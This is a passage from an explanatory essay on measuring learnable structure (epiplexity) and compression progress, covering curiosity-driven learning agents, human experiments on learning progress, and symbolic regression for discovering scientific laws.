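Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of a neural network. The simplest method counts how many more bits the network needs to encode the training data as it learns than it would need once trained. In the earlier example of a 10-million-character text, the network used 22 million bits as it learned and would need 20 million once trained, so the estimate is 2 million bits of structure. This method is convenient but gives no guaranteed bound. A stricter method typically gives estimates several times smaller and takes 2 to 10 times as long, but the two usually rank data sets similarly.

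Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, which include Wheeler's example, Rule 30. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The networks learned to do this almost at once for Rule 15 and made no progress for Rule 30. They improved slowly throughout training for Rule 54, so only this rule produced high epiplexity. Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish the three rules, because they are equally short.

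More computing power can reduce the structure an observer finds. In another test with Rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly had to learn about the moving patterns the rule produces, and their epiplexity rose with training. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule itself. Similarly, biologists and meteorologists may need many laws that a being able to simulate every atom would not need.

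The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. With the position first, the games were harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Text had more epiplexity than chess games, which had more than small photographs. Over 99 percent of the information in the photographs was noise.

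Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its usefulness. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) makes a similar point about training a network to maximise an approximation of epiplexity. Epiplexity is also normally measured after the fact, as in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which uses it to diagnose what models have learned from data they generated themselves.

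### Forecasting from the learning curve

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned the measure into a forecast. During training, they repeatedly fit a curve to a network's error in each subject area. In the simplest case the curve is

error after n words = floor + β n^(−α)

where the floor is the error that no amount of training will remove. The predicted gain in epiplexity from one more word is then α times the distance between the current error and the floor. With α at 0.3, a subject with an error of 3 bits per word and an estimated floor of 2 promises 0.3 bits from the next word. A subject with the same error and a floor of 2.9 promises 0.03, and pure static, already at its floor, promises nothing. The program takes more of its training text from the subjects with the highest predicted gains.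 The full method also estimates how far text on one subject helps with another.

This method improved results slightly. Over ten language tests, networks with 1.3 billion parameters scored an average of 43.3 percent with it, 42.8 percent with the best earlier selection method and 42.2 percent without selection. For networks a tenth of that size, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points. The evidence that epiplexity itself predicts success on new tasks is weaker, because the correlation of 0.88 comes from only five bodies of text.

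Su and colleagues also trained a network to write practice text for another network, and rewarded it for how much each batch improved the learner's predictions of everything written so far. This is close to Schmidhuber's rule of scoring the old and new compressors on the same history. When the reward counted only improvement on the current batch, the writer's text drifted towards noise. But on later language tests, learners did nearly as well with text from a writer without this training.

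The forecast depends on the fitted floor. A smooth curve can predict that steady improvement will slow, but it can't predict a sudden drop after a long flat stretch, which is how a new law would appear.

### The 2026 theorem

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorem of May 2026 is about such drops in description length. It treats the agent's compressed history and the new object as one string x, so a bit saved on the old records counts as much as a bit saved on the new object. The agent has tried all models shorter than t bits. Its best description of x so far takes k bits, and the last improvement came with a model of m bits. The stagnation length is t − m, the range of model lengths the agent has searched since then without finding a shorter description.

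They want to predict the further saving. *Position*, a set of conference slides by Schmidhuber and Herrmann on the same work, defines interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". Schmidhuber's 2010 formula defined it as the progress just made.

The proof counts strings. If the best description of a string has k bits and m of them are structure, the other k − m bits are noise and can take any values. About 2^(k − m) strings therefore share the same curve, as Vereshchagin and Shen had proved. Suppose the best description found so far takes 100 bits, the last drop came at a model size of 20 bits, and the search has reached models of 30 bits. About 2^80 such strings have no further drop. Only about 2^71 have another drop at 30 bits or later, because they have at least 30 bits of structure and therefore fewer bits of noise. If all strings of the same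 length are equally likely, the chance of another drop is about 1 in 500. That chance halves with each further bit of model size searched without a drop.

Under Solomonoff's prior, the chance also halves with each bit, but it starts much higher. The table applies the formulas to this example without their error terms.

| Stagnation length | Chance of another drop, equal prior | Expected saving | Chance of another drop, Solomonoff's prior | Expected saving |
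|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 5.9% | 0.12 bits | 82% | 31 bits |
| 10 bits | 0.2% | 0.004 bits | 12% | 4.2 bits |
| 20 bits | 0.0002% | 0.000004 bits | 0.01% | 0.003 bits |

The difference arises because strings with a large saving still to come are scarce. Each extra bit of saving halves their number, so under an equal prior the next drop, if there is one, saves only about 2 bits on average. Solomonoff's prior doubles a string's probability for each bit cut from the length of its shortest program, which cancels the scarcity. All final lengths between t and k are then about equally likely, and a drop saves on average half the remaining gap of k − t bits. A drop is also about k − t times as likely, so the expected saving is about (k − t)²/4 times as large. At a stagnation length of 20 bits the gap is 60 bits, and the full formula gives a factor of 885.

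The speed prior, which penalises long computations, predicts almost no further progress. A program responsible for a later drop may have to run for about BB(30) steps instead of BB(20), and the prior gives such a program almost no weight. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe this as partly an artefact of the time scale, and they expect a milder decline at realistic running times.

Under both of the other priors, up to the same error terms, half the probability of another drop lies within the next bit of model length and 97 percent within the next five bits. The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter.

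### Three small computers

No real computer can run for Busy Beaver times, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also checked the pattern with short programs and ordinary time limits. They used three very different systems, each of which can carry out any computation if given unlimited memory.

A tag system repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string of symbols, deletes the first two and adds others at the end according to a rule. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran all rule sets with a combined length of up to 13 symbols, about 120 million programs. For the cellular automaton Rule 110, they tried all 34 million starting patterns of up to 25 cells on a ring of 512, and took the first state that occurred twice as the output. They also ran about 2.3 billion programs of up to 11 characters in Brainfuck, a programming language with eight one-character instructions, but left out the instruction that reads input.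 No run lasted more than 100,000 steps.

Many outputs came from several programs with different lengths and running times. For each of these outputs, the curve of shortest program length against time shows how much further the length would fall after a given number of steps without progress. In all three systems, the average remaining reduction shrank as the number of steps without progress grew, and it was larger under Solomonoff's prior than under the length prior. Under the speed prior, the prospects for further reduction were better than in the theorem. For Rule 110, the speed prior gave nearly the same results as Solomonoff's prior, because no program finishes very quickly and so the penalty for time makes little difference.

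These results show that the pattern extends beyond Busy Beaver times, but part of the decline was probably inevitable, because an output that has gone 90,000 steps without progress has at most 10,000 left before the cutoff. The programs are also so short that few bits remain to be saved on any output. The outputs are whatever tiny programs happen to print, whereas a scientist's records come from instruments and contain noise.

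### Applying the result to research

The theorem's unit is a bit of model length, not a year, so it doesn't imply that a second year without progress halves the chance of a breakthrough. Each additional bit can correspond to an enormous increase in computing time, and once m is larger than a few dozen bits, no physical search would cover even one more. Only the experiments, which measure stagnation in ordinary steps, support applying the rule to ordinary time.

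The theorem's error terms are a separate problem, because each exponent is accurate only to within some multiple of log₂ n, where n is the length of the data. For a million-bit record, log₂ n is about 20, so even if the unknown multiple is 1, the stated chance could be wrong by a factor of about a million in either direction. A stagnation of 20 bits then gives no useful bound on the chance, while one of 200 bits still puts it below 2^(−180). The theorem is therefore informative only after a very long stagnation, and a researcher usually has to decide much earlier whether to give up.

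Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-tuned learning system stays close to the ideal curve. But a neural network follows only one path through the possible models, and it may stop improving because its training method is stuck, even though the data still contain regularities. The theorem also requires some past progress to extrapolate from, so an agent can use it to decide whether to continue with a problem, but not which of two new problems to start first.

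People usually decide where to look for further regularity by considering what a problem is about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat knowledge of the subject as a better prior. An agent that knows a recording is mostly static should expect the curve to flatten early, whereas one studying a mathematical proof should expect steady progress over many drops. Another approach is to ask a language model what people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt that it will work for subjects people have not explored, or for learners that differ greatly from humans.

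Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that, for the natural world, the priors in the theorem give too little weight to older discoveries. Living things, weather and climate seem to have regularities at many levels, and each discovery exposes new puzzles. For such objects, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber call scale-free, a long record of progress should predict further progress better than the date of the last success does. They have not found a prior that favours these objects.

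The history of gravity supports their suspicion. Newton's law stood for 228 years before Einstein improved on it, and a physicist who counted only the years since the last new law would have abandoned the subject long before. A defender of the recency rule could reply that progress never stopped, since astronomers found Neptune in 1846, which explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But then the rule's advice depends on whether the physicist counts the law of gravity and the solar system as one problem or two, which the theorem doesn't determine.

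Many practical systems that choose their own tasks do so based on the size of their latest gains. Suppose an agent saved 600 bits on one problem 1,000 steps ago and 20 bits on another 10 steps ago. A rule based on size would select the first problem, while the theorem implies choosing the second because its saving is more recent. This result follows from priors under which the size of past savings has almost no bearing on future ones. Size may well matter if nature is scale-free. Herrmann and Schmidhuber did not compare the two rules on a real learning task.

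## Tests in artificial learners and in people

Schmidhuber meant his theory to describe people as well as machines, and in 2008 he proposed a way to test it. Volunteers would try to predict sequences of events containing patterns of varying difficulty, and would rate how rewarding this felt as their predictions improved. If he is right, the reward should be strongest while predictions are improving fastest, and should vanish once they are perfect or have stopped improving. His own evidence was an anecdote about learning to juggle three balls as an adult, when he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress.

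Most later experiments on people have recorded what participants choose to practise, not how rewarded they feel. Experiments on artificial agents can show which rewards help an agent learn, but they can't show what motivates people, because the designers choose the reward.

### Rewarding error in video games

Many of the best-known curious agents of the 2010s used the 1990 reward, prediction error, even though it draws agents to noise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict exactly where each leaf will be, so its error in predicting the image stays high, and so does its reward. Pathak and colleagues knew that rewarding learning progress would be one solution, but they had no computationally feasible way to measure it, so they tried to filter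 out the noise instead.

Their system therefore predicts an encoding of the image. One network receives two successive images and learns to infer which action the agent took between them. It needs to encode only what the agent's actions affect, so it doesn't need to encode the leaves. Another network predicts the encoding of the next image, and its prediction error is the reward.

The main test was a maze of nine rooms in the video game *Doom*, where the only external reward was for finding a vest. Starting from a room 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest, while the curious agent learned to find it every time, even when white noise filled 40 percent of its view. From a room 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of its three runs, and an agent that predicted the raw image never succeeded. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with curiosity as its only reward,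 the agent got through just over 30 percent of the first level, a little short of a pit that it could cross only with a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents without external rewards, such as game points, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With Pathak's encoding, the curious agent scored more points than a randomly acting one in 75 percent of the Atari games, but did worse in a few. It also learned to avoid dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent's success partly reflects how people design games, since a good game leads the player from one new thing to the next.

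These games contained little noise, so Burda and colleagues built the noisy television, previously a thought experiment. They put a screen in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents usually learned to reach the goal every time when there was no screen. The screen drastically slowed their learning, though some still succeeded if the experiment ran long enough. Pathak's encoding could not solve this problem because it keeps whatever the agent's actions affect, and here the agent's own action changed the picture.

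### Rewarding progress

In 2007, Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their colleagues built a system driven by learning progress. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes their agent as seeking states where it expects its squared error to fall. The agent divides possible situations into regions and tracks its progress in each. This avoids relying on two measurements of a single event, which Oudeyer objected to in the 1991 system. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues note that later robots of this kind learned skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours. But dividing situations into regions works only if they vary in a few ways, so it doesn't work for camera images, which vary in thousands.

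*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared error and progress directly. Its agent moves around a grid of 900 squares, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each square's picture stays the same, while in the other half it changes at random on every visit. The agent's world model has to learn the fixed pictures.

Their reward starts from the same rule as compression progress, scoring the old and new models on the whole history, which soon takes too long. But over a whole run most of the terms cancel, as they do for compression progress, and each observation contributes only its error when the agent saw it minus its error at the end of training. Bhaskara and Wang therefore pay the agent this difference immediately, using a second network, the critic, to estimate the final error:

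reward = current error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

The table gives the average error on the fixed pictures after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares with few earlier visits | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliarity of the square, judged by a network | 2.22 |
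| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true remaining error | 1.74 |

A model that gave every pixel even odds would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures. It spent nearly all its time in the random half. The critic succeeded because it is easier to learn how unpredictable a square is than to learn its picture. By step 400 its estimate for the random squares was within 5 percent of the true value.

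The agent rewarded for the fall in error after one training step did worse than one that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang present this as Schmidhuber's 1991 reward, but their version leaves out his confidence network, which was meant to average out chance fluctuations. The critic has a similar function. The result therefore supports both Oudeyer's argument against measuring progress from single observations and Schmidhuber's reply that averaging solves the problem. Random movement is also unusually effective on a grid without obstacles, and it is not yet known how the critic performs in richer worlds.

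Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found that rewarding progress can reduce exploration when there is no noise. Besides its world model, their agent has a second network that estimates the world model's error before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. One test used a simulated car on a hill and measured how many of 100 possible combinations of position and speed each agent reached. Without noise, the progress-seeking agent reached 77 percent of them, while an agent with Pathak's reward reached 91 percent. The researchers then added an action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The progress-seeking agent's coverage fell to 67 percent, and that of the agent with Pathak's reward fell to 13 percent.

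An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models fell from 91 percent to 61 percent. Its difference from the progress-seeking agent in the noisy version may be due to chance, because there were only five runs and the results varied widely. Of the rewards tested in a three-room maze, the progress reward did best in both noisy versions and slightly worse than a novelty reward in the version without noise. Error-based rewards are still used. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes DySCOVER, a robot system that calculates curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models.

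### A language model that estimates its own progress

An agent with thousands of possible goals can't keep testing itself on all of them to find out where it is improving. Gaven and colleagues studied this problem with a small language model of 248 million parameters in a text-only world called Little-Zoo. The model's goals are to pick up an object or to grow a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 percent were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water that plants need. About 25 goals, or 0.1 percent, were achievable and involved carnivores.

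A second copy of the language model estimates the agent's chance of success at any goal. The system compares the current estimate with one from an earlier version of this copy, and usually picks goals in proportion to the difference. Because the copy learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, practice at growing one plant also changes the estimates for growing others.

Within 500,000 attempts, this agent reached a success rate of at least 90 percent on all four kinds of goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately did not. An agent that was told which goals belonged together learned even faster. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average. Tracking each goal separately gave an average error of 0.53, because that method starts every new goal at a success rate of zero.

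All these agents except the random chooser sought learning progress, so the experiment shows how to estimate progress in a large set of goals. It doesn't show that progress is a better guide than, say, medium difficulty.

MAGELLAN also ignores the direction of change, so a falling success rate attracts as much practice as a rising one. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend this for models of human curiosity too. It makes sense for choosing what to practise, since a skill that is getting worse needs attention. MAGELLAN needs less protection against forgetting and relearning than Schmidhuber's agents do, because its agent is rewarded for reaching goals and uses progress only to choose which goal to try next.

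### What people choose to practise

The earliest test on people that Schmidhuber cites is from 2005, when Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used information gain, which they called Bayesian surprise, to explain where people look. According to Schmidhuber, it explained some patterns of visual attention better than some earlier approaches did. This supports information gain as a description of attention, but it is weak evidence about what people find rewarding, because they move their eyes several times a second, often without deciding to.

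Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied choices over a longer period. In their online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and learned at once whether they were right. The monsters came from four families, and the answers for one family were random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, players made 250 more, choosing the family each time. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families and expected a test. The others could play as they liked. The table shows how players in each group divided their 250 guesses.

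| What determines the monster's food | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Nothing (random) | 36.9% | 23.4% |

These figures seem to count against Schmidhuber's theory, though both results have other explanations. The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the family with nothing to learn, and those who were free to choose preferred the easiest. The first group had been told to learn about all four families, which implied that each could be learned. The second group had to make 250 guesses for a flat payment of one dollar, so some may have stayed with the easiest family to save effort.

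Ten and colleagues then looked for a formula that predicted each person's choices. It scored each family by a weighted sum of the person's success rate over the last 15 guesses in that family and their learning progress, which is the change in that rate between the earlier and later guesses. This formula fitted better than one with either term alone for 71 percent of the people told to learn and 74 percent of the others.

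A plain record of 250 choices among four families takes 500 bits. Using the formula's predictions shortens the average person's record to about 355 bits, including a small penalty for the formula's adjustable numbers. On average, this is about 16 bits shorter than the record using each person's next-best formula. Penalizing the extra weight by Rissanen's rule would reduce this difference by only about 2.5 bits.

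So progress helps predict what people choose, but this doesn't mean that everybody seeks it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was about 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave families in which they were improving. The measure of progress is also noisy. If the 15 guesses are split into seven and eight, chance alone typically changes the success rate on the random family by about 26 percentage points.

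Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought difficulty. This was largely because the difficulty-seekers spent more time on the random family. But Ten and colleagues grouped people by the choices they made, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

### Progress, medium difficulty or novelty

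A person who seeks medium difficulty or novelty often makes the same choices as one who seeks progress. Suppose someone's success rate in a two-choice game rises along an S-shaped curve from 50 to 100 percent. Progress is fastest at about 75 percent, when the game is also of medium difficulty and probably still fairly new. The three motives predict different behaviour only in less typical activities.

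| Activity | Seeking progress | Seeking medium difficulty | Seeking novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, with success rising past 75% | Stay | Stay | Stay while it is new |
| Monsters that eat chips three times in four, at random | Leave | Stay | Leave once it is familiar |
| A new family with completely random answers | Leave after a short trial | Leave | Stay while it is new |

Always guessing chips in the second case gives a success rate of 75 percent that never improves. Ten and colleagues had no activity like this. Their unlearnable family was also the hardest, so people seeking progress and people seeking medium difficulty would both have avoided it. Their formula couldn't represent a preference for medium difficulty either, because it could only favor higher success rates or lower ones. Some of the apparent effect of progress may therefore be a preference for medium difficulty.

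Earlier studies had found that people prefer medium difficulty in trivia questions and art, and that infants' attention follows a similar pattern. Ten and colleagues suggest that this preference may come from people monitoring their learning progress. That is plausible, but showing it would require activities that stay at medium difficulty while people make no progress.

Novelty was hard to test in the game because a family's novelty depended only on how often the player had already chosen it. Explaining choices by novelty would therefore partly mean explaining them by earlier choices. Success rate and progress still mattered even with a term for familiarity added to the analysis.

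Later experiments found that learning progress and novelty both affect what people explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people explore several environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. The more progress people were making in an environment, the more likely they were to stay. When they moved on, their choice of the next environment depended on how much progress they expected to make there and how new it looked.

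Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found much the same in 102 children. The children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters whenever they liked. They tended to choose characters that were newer and offered more learning progress. Children who were more interested in learning progress also learned better.

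*Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* argues that a group average can combine people with different motives, so researchers need to measure individual differences to identify what drives exploration. The wide spread of weights in the monster game also suggests that people's motives differ. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments because existing ones don't settle which definition of progress people use.

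There is some evidence against a simple trade-off between progress and effort. Schmidhuber expects an observer to lose interest in data that would take more effort to compress than other data, but *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expect to make has no effect on how curious they are. However, someone may be very curious about a question and still decide that it would take too long to answer.

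### From success rates to saved bits

Most of these studies measure improvement in performance or prediction rather than bits saved, so they are only indirect evidence about compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat learning progress and compression progress as closely related and expect their results to apply largely to both. But learning progress can be calculated from any measure of error and doesn't include the size of the model.

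Ten and colleagues' measure of progress can differ considerably from the number of bits saved, even in the monster game. Without a rule, each answer takes 1 bit to record. Someone who predicts answers with 75 percent confidence, and is right that often, needs an average of 0.81 bits per answer, and someone who is always certain and right needs none. Going from 50 to 75 percent therefore saves 0.19 bits per answer, while going from 75 to 100 percent saves 0.81. Both steps are equal progress by Ten and colleagues' measure, but the second saves more than four times as many bits.

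The compression-progress reward also counts the bits saved in encoding old observations. Suppose two groups learn the same rule at the same speed, but one has first watched 1,000 unexplained examples and the other only ten. Their success rates improve equally, so a theory based on performance predicts that they will enjoy the discovery equally. If people are instead rewarded for saved bits, and remember enough of what they saw, the first group should enjoy it far more.

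## Machines that find laws in given data

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the program calculates the best constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, combining variables and constants with operations such as addition, powers and logarithms. It uses only the first of Schmidhuber's two claims, that explaining data means describing them briefly, because somebody else has already collected the data. As with the falling ball, a complicated enough formula will fit any readings, so the program needs a rule for weighing accuracy against simplicity.

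### From BACON to AI Feynman

BACON, which Pat Langley and his colleagues developed from the late 1970s, compared columns of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product. Each result became a new column, and the program stopped when a column was constant. For the planets' distances from the sun, D, and their orbital periods, P, the ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplied D by D/P to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those two and got D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) places BACON in a period when researchers treated discovery as a search guided by rules of thumb.

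Later programs searched more widely, usually with a genetic algorithm. As Desmond (2025) explains in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, such an algorithm starts with random formulas, discards those that fit badly, and produces new ones by changing parts of the survivors or swapping parts between them. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used this method to find conserved quantities in recordings of swinging pendulums. A useless formula such as x − x is also constant, so they required each formula to predict correctly how one variable changes relative to another.

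AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, rediscovered 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It looked for symmetries that would divide a problem into smaller ones, and it scored formulas partly by description length. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022), Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira object that AI Feynman recorded every real-valued constant to the same arbitrary precision, 2^(−30). A constant near 1 then takes about 30 bits, even if the data determine only its first two digits.

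### Five million formulas for the expanding universe

Bartlett and colleagues' own method tries every formula up to a certain size. They write each formula as a tree whose nodes are operations, constants and variables, so a straight line, θ₀x + θ₁, has five nodes. With eight symbols and at most ten nodes, there are 5.2 million valid formulas. Many are equivalent. For instance, θx and x/θ can both represent any line through the origin. After the program removes the duplicates it can recognise, 134,234 formulas remain. It then finds the best constants for each one, starting from up to 30 random points in case a search gets stuck.

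Each formula's score is its description length:

total = bits for the residuals + k × log₂ n + bits for the constants

The residuals are the differences between the formula's predictions and the readings, k is the number of nodes, and n is the number of different symbols in the formula. Each constant gets only as many digits as the data justify, according to Wallace and Freeman's rounding rule.

Bartlett and colleagues applied this to 32 estimates of how fast the universe was expanding at different times, which astronomers had obtained from the ages of old galaxies. The expansion rate is H, and the redshift z is the fraction by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. In standard cosmology, the Friedmann equation sets H² equal to a constant, for dark energy, plus a term proportional to (1 + z)³, for matter. The scores in the table are the published ones converted to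 bits, minus a constant that is the same for every formula.

| Formula for H² | Residuals | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀(1 + z)² | 12.1 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 23.6 |
| θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³ (Friedmann) | 10.5 | 18.0 | 5.4 | 33.9 |
| θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)^θ₂ | 10.5 | 16.3 | 9.4 | 36.2 |

The Friedmann equation fits slightly better than the simplest formula, but its structure takes 18 bits, because each of its nine nodes is one of four kinds and so takes 2 bits. It ranks 39th, and the odds favour the top formula over it by about 1,240 to 1. The score omits the bits needed to specify which symbols a formula uses, but including them would add about 6 bits to either formula and hardly change the comparison.

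This result gives cosmologists no reason to abandon the Friedmann equation. Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial data from the equation and found that, with errors of 20 percent, like those in the real data, it ranks first only after about 1,000 measurements. With errors of 5 percent, ten measurements are enough.

A different formula, H² = θ₀(1 + z)^(1+z), also gave the shortest description of a larger data set of 1,590 exploding stars, by about 7 bits. At low redshifts, this formula happens to be close to the Friedmann equation if matter makes up about a third of the universe's energy. At z = 0.5, the formula gives 1.84 times today's value of H² and the Friedmann equation gives 1.79, but at z = 2 they give 27 and 9.7. Most of the observed stars are at redshifts below 1, so the shortest description of these observations is a poor guide to earlier times.

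Trying every formula can find the correct one where other methods miss it. In a test with 100,000 error-free points on a bell curve, Bartlett and colleagues' program found the exact formula. Of the five other programs that Desmond compares with it, four missed the formula and one found it only in a needlessly complicated form. But the computing time grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and the published version handles only one variable, so it could not find Newton's law of gravity, which relates a force to two masses and a distance.

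### When noise hides the true formula

The test with artificial expansion data illustrates a general limit. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) studied when a program can recover the formula behind noisy data. They used the Bayesian machine scientist, which repeatedly proposes small changes to a formula, such as replacing an operation or adding a term. It accepts every change that shortens the total description and some that lengthen it, so that it can escape dead ends. The length it assigns to a formula depends on how often each operation occurs in an existing collection of equations.

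At high noise, the main rival to the true formula is a plain constant. Suppose the true curve varies around its average with variance v, and the noise has variance s². The residuals then have variance v + s² under the constant and s² under the true formula. Over N readings the true formula saves

(N/2) × log₂(1 + v/s²) bits

on the residuals, but it takes more bits to state. If the noise is so large that this saving is less than the extra bits, the constant gives the shorter description.

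For example, suppose the true formula's structure takes 20 bits more to describe than the constant's, and the formula has two extra parameters at ½ log₂ N bits each. With 100 readings, the true formula takes about 27 more bits to describe, and the constant gives a shorter total description once the noise's standard deviation exceeds 1.5 times the curve's. With 400 readings, the threshold is about 3.1 times.

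These thresholds are upper limits, because a third formula may give a shorter description than the true one at lower noise. In simulations with 25 to 400 readings, the program's success rate at recovering the true formula dropped abruptly near the calculated threshold. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the threshold no method can identify the formula from the data alone. A physicist might still choose correctly by using a theory based on other evidence. Predictions remain about as good as possible above the threshold, because noise causes most of the error whichever formula one uses. Predictions are worst, relative to the noise, near the threshold.

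In *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression*, Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2025) simulated observations of galaxy clusters whose dark matter followed a standard nine-node formula. Their description of the data stated the formula once and gave each cluster its own constants. With errors of about 5 percent, exhaustive search recovered the formula from as few as 20 clusters. With the larger errors typical of current surveys, simpler formulas scored better than the true one.

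### Concepts and language models

Symbolic regression usually produces one formula for one data set. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) describe a program that builds up concepts and laws over many experiments. They gave it noisy data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. It starts with only the concepts of position, length and time. In each trial, it takes one experiment and a few concepts and searches for a combination of those concepts that stays constant or equals zero. For example, when different balls hang from the same spring, each ball stretches it by a characteristic amount, which the program uses as a measure of the ball's mass.

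If a law holds in several experiments but fails in another, AI-Newton tries adding a simple term to it. For example, kinetic energy is conserved when balls collide elastically but not when a ball bounces on a spring. Adding a term for the energy stored in the spring restores the conservation law. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, the program found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

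AI-Newton's concepts shorten descriptions, although the program does not score its laws in bits. In coordinates, the equation for a ball attached to a spring on a slope is long, and every arrangement of balls and springs needs a different equation. Once mass, acceleration and potential energy are defined, all of these equations follow from one short law.

Language models now search for laws too, by proposing formulas and running code to fit them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 118 problems from current research. In one test, the models looked for formulas in existing data. The best model, GPT-6, averaged 51 on a scale where 50 means fitting the data as well as the best published formula and 100 means perfect prediction.

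In the other test, the researchers added new terms to a published formula, hid the result in a simulator and let the models request measurements. GPT-6 recovered the complete formula in 42 percent of the problems, while the average for all fourteen models was about 12 percent. Memory helped the models find the published part but not the new terms. In the problem based on the Beer–Lambert law of light absorption, all fourteen models recovered the law, but none found the complete formula.

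A better fit was also only weak evidence that a formula was scientifically valid. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more valid about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that does not exist. Choosing the shortest description could rule out such a peak if it fitted only a few stray readings, but not if it shortened the description of the whole record.

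Several weaker models tried formulas about as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own answers. In 60 percent of cases, another of the five was at least as good as the one it chose on both fit and validity, and better on one.

### A company audits its program's discoveries

A program that accepts hundreds of relations needs a way to distinguish laws from correlations. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, tried to do this by compression, using the records of a discovery program that their Beijing biotechnology company runs. The program searches public archives of planetary orbits, spectra, crystals and other data. It typically accepts a relation that accounts for at least half the variation (R² ≥ 0.5) in data set aside for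 testing.

For each of the 252 accepted relations, Mao and Zou divided the number of bits needed to encode the data without the relation by the number needed with it, counting the bits for the formula itself. All eight relations with a ratio above 1.5 were known laws or identities. Four were the same law, relating a planet's speed to its distance from the sun, applied to Mercury, Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Two were forms of Rydberg's formula for the spectrum of hydrogen. The other two were identities, one of them the formula for the volume of a crystal's unit cell. Ratios were 1 or below for 216 relations, and Mao and Zou conclude that 86 percent of the ledger "compresses nothing".

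The match at the top is unlikely to be chance. Even if repeated forms count only once, the four laws or identities among the 62 distinct forms take the top four places. A random ranking would produce this about once in 560,000 tries. But this is one ledger, and Mao and Zou decided by hand which relations were laws, though they did so before ranking them.

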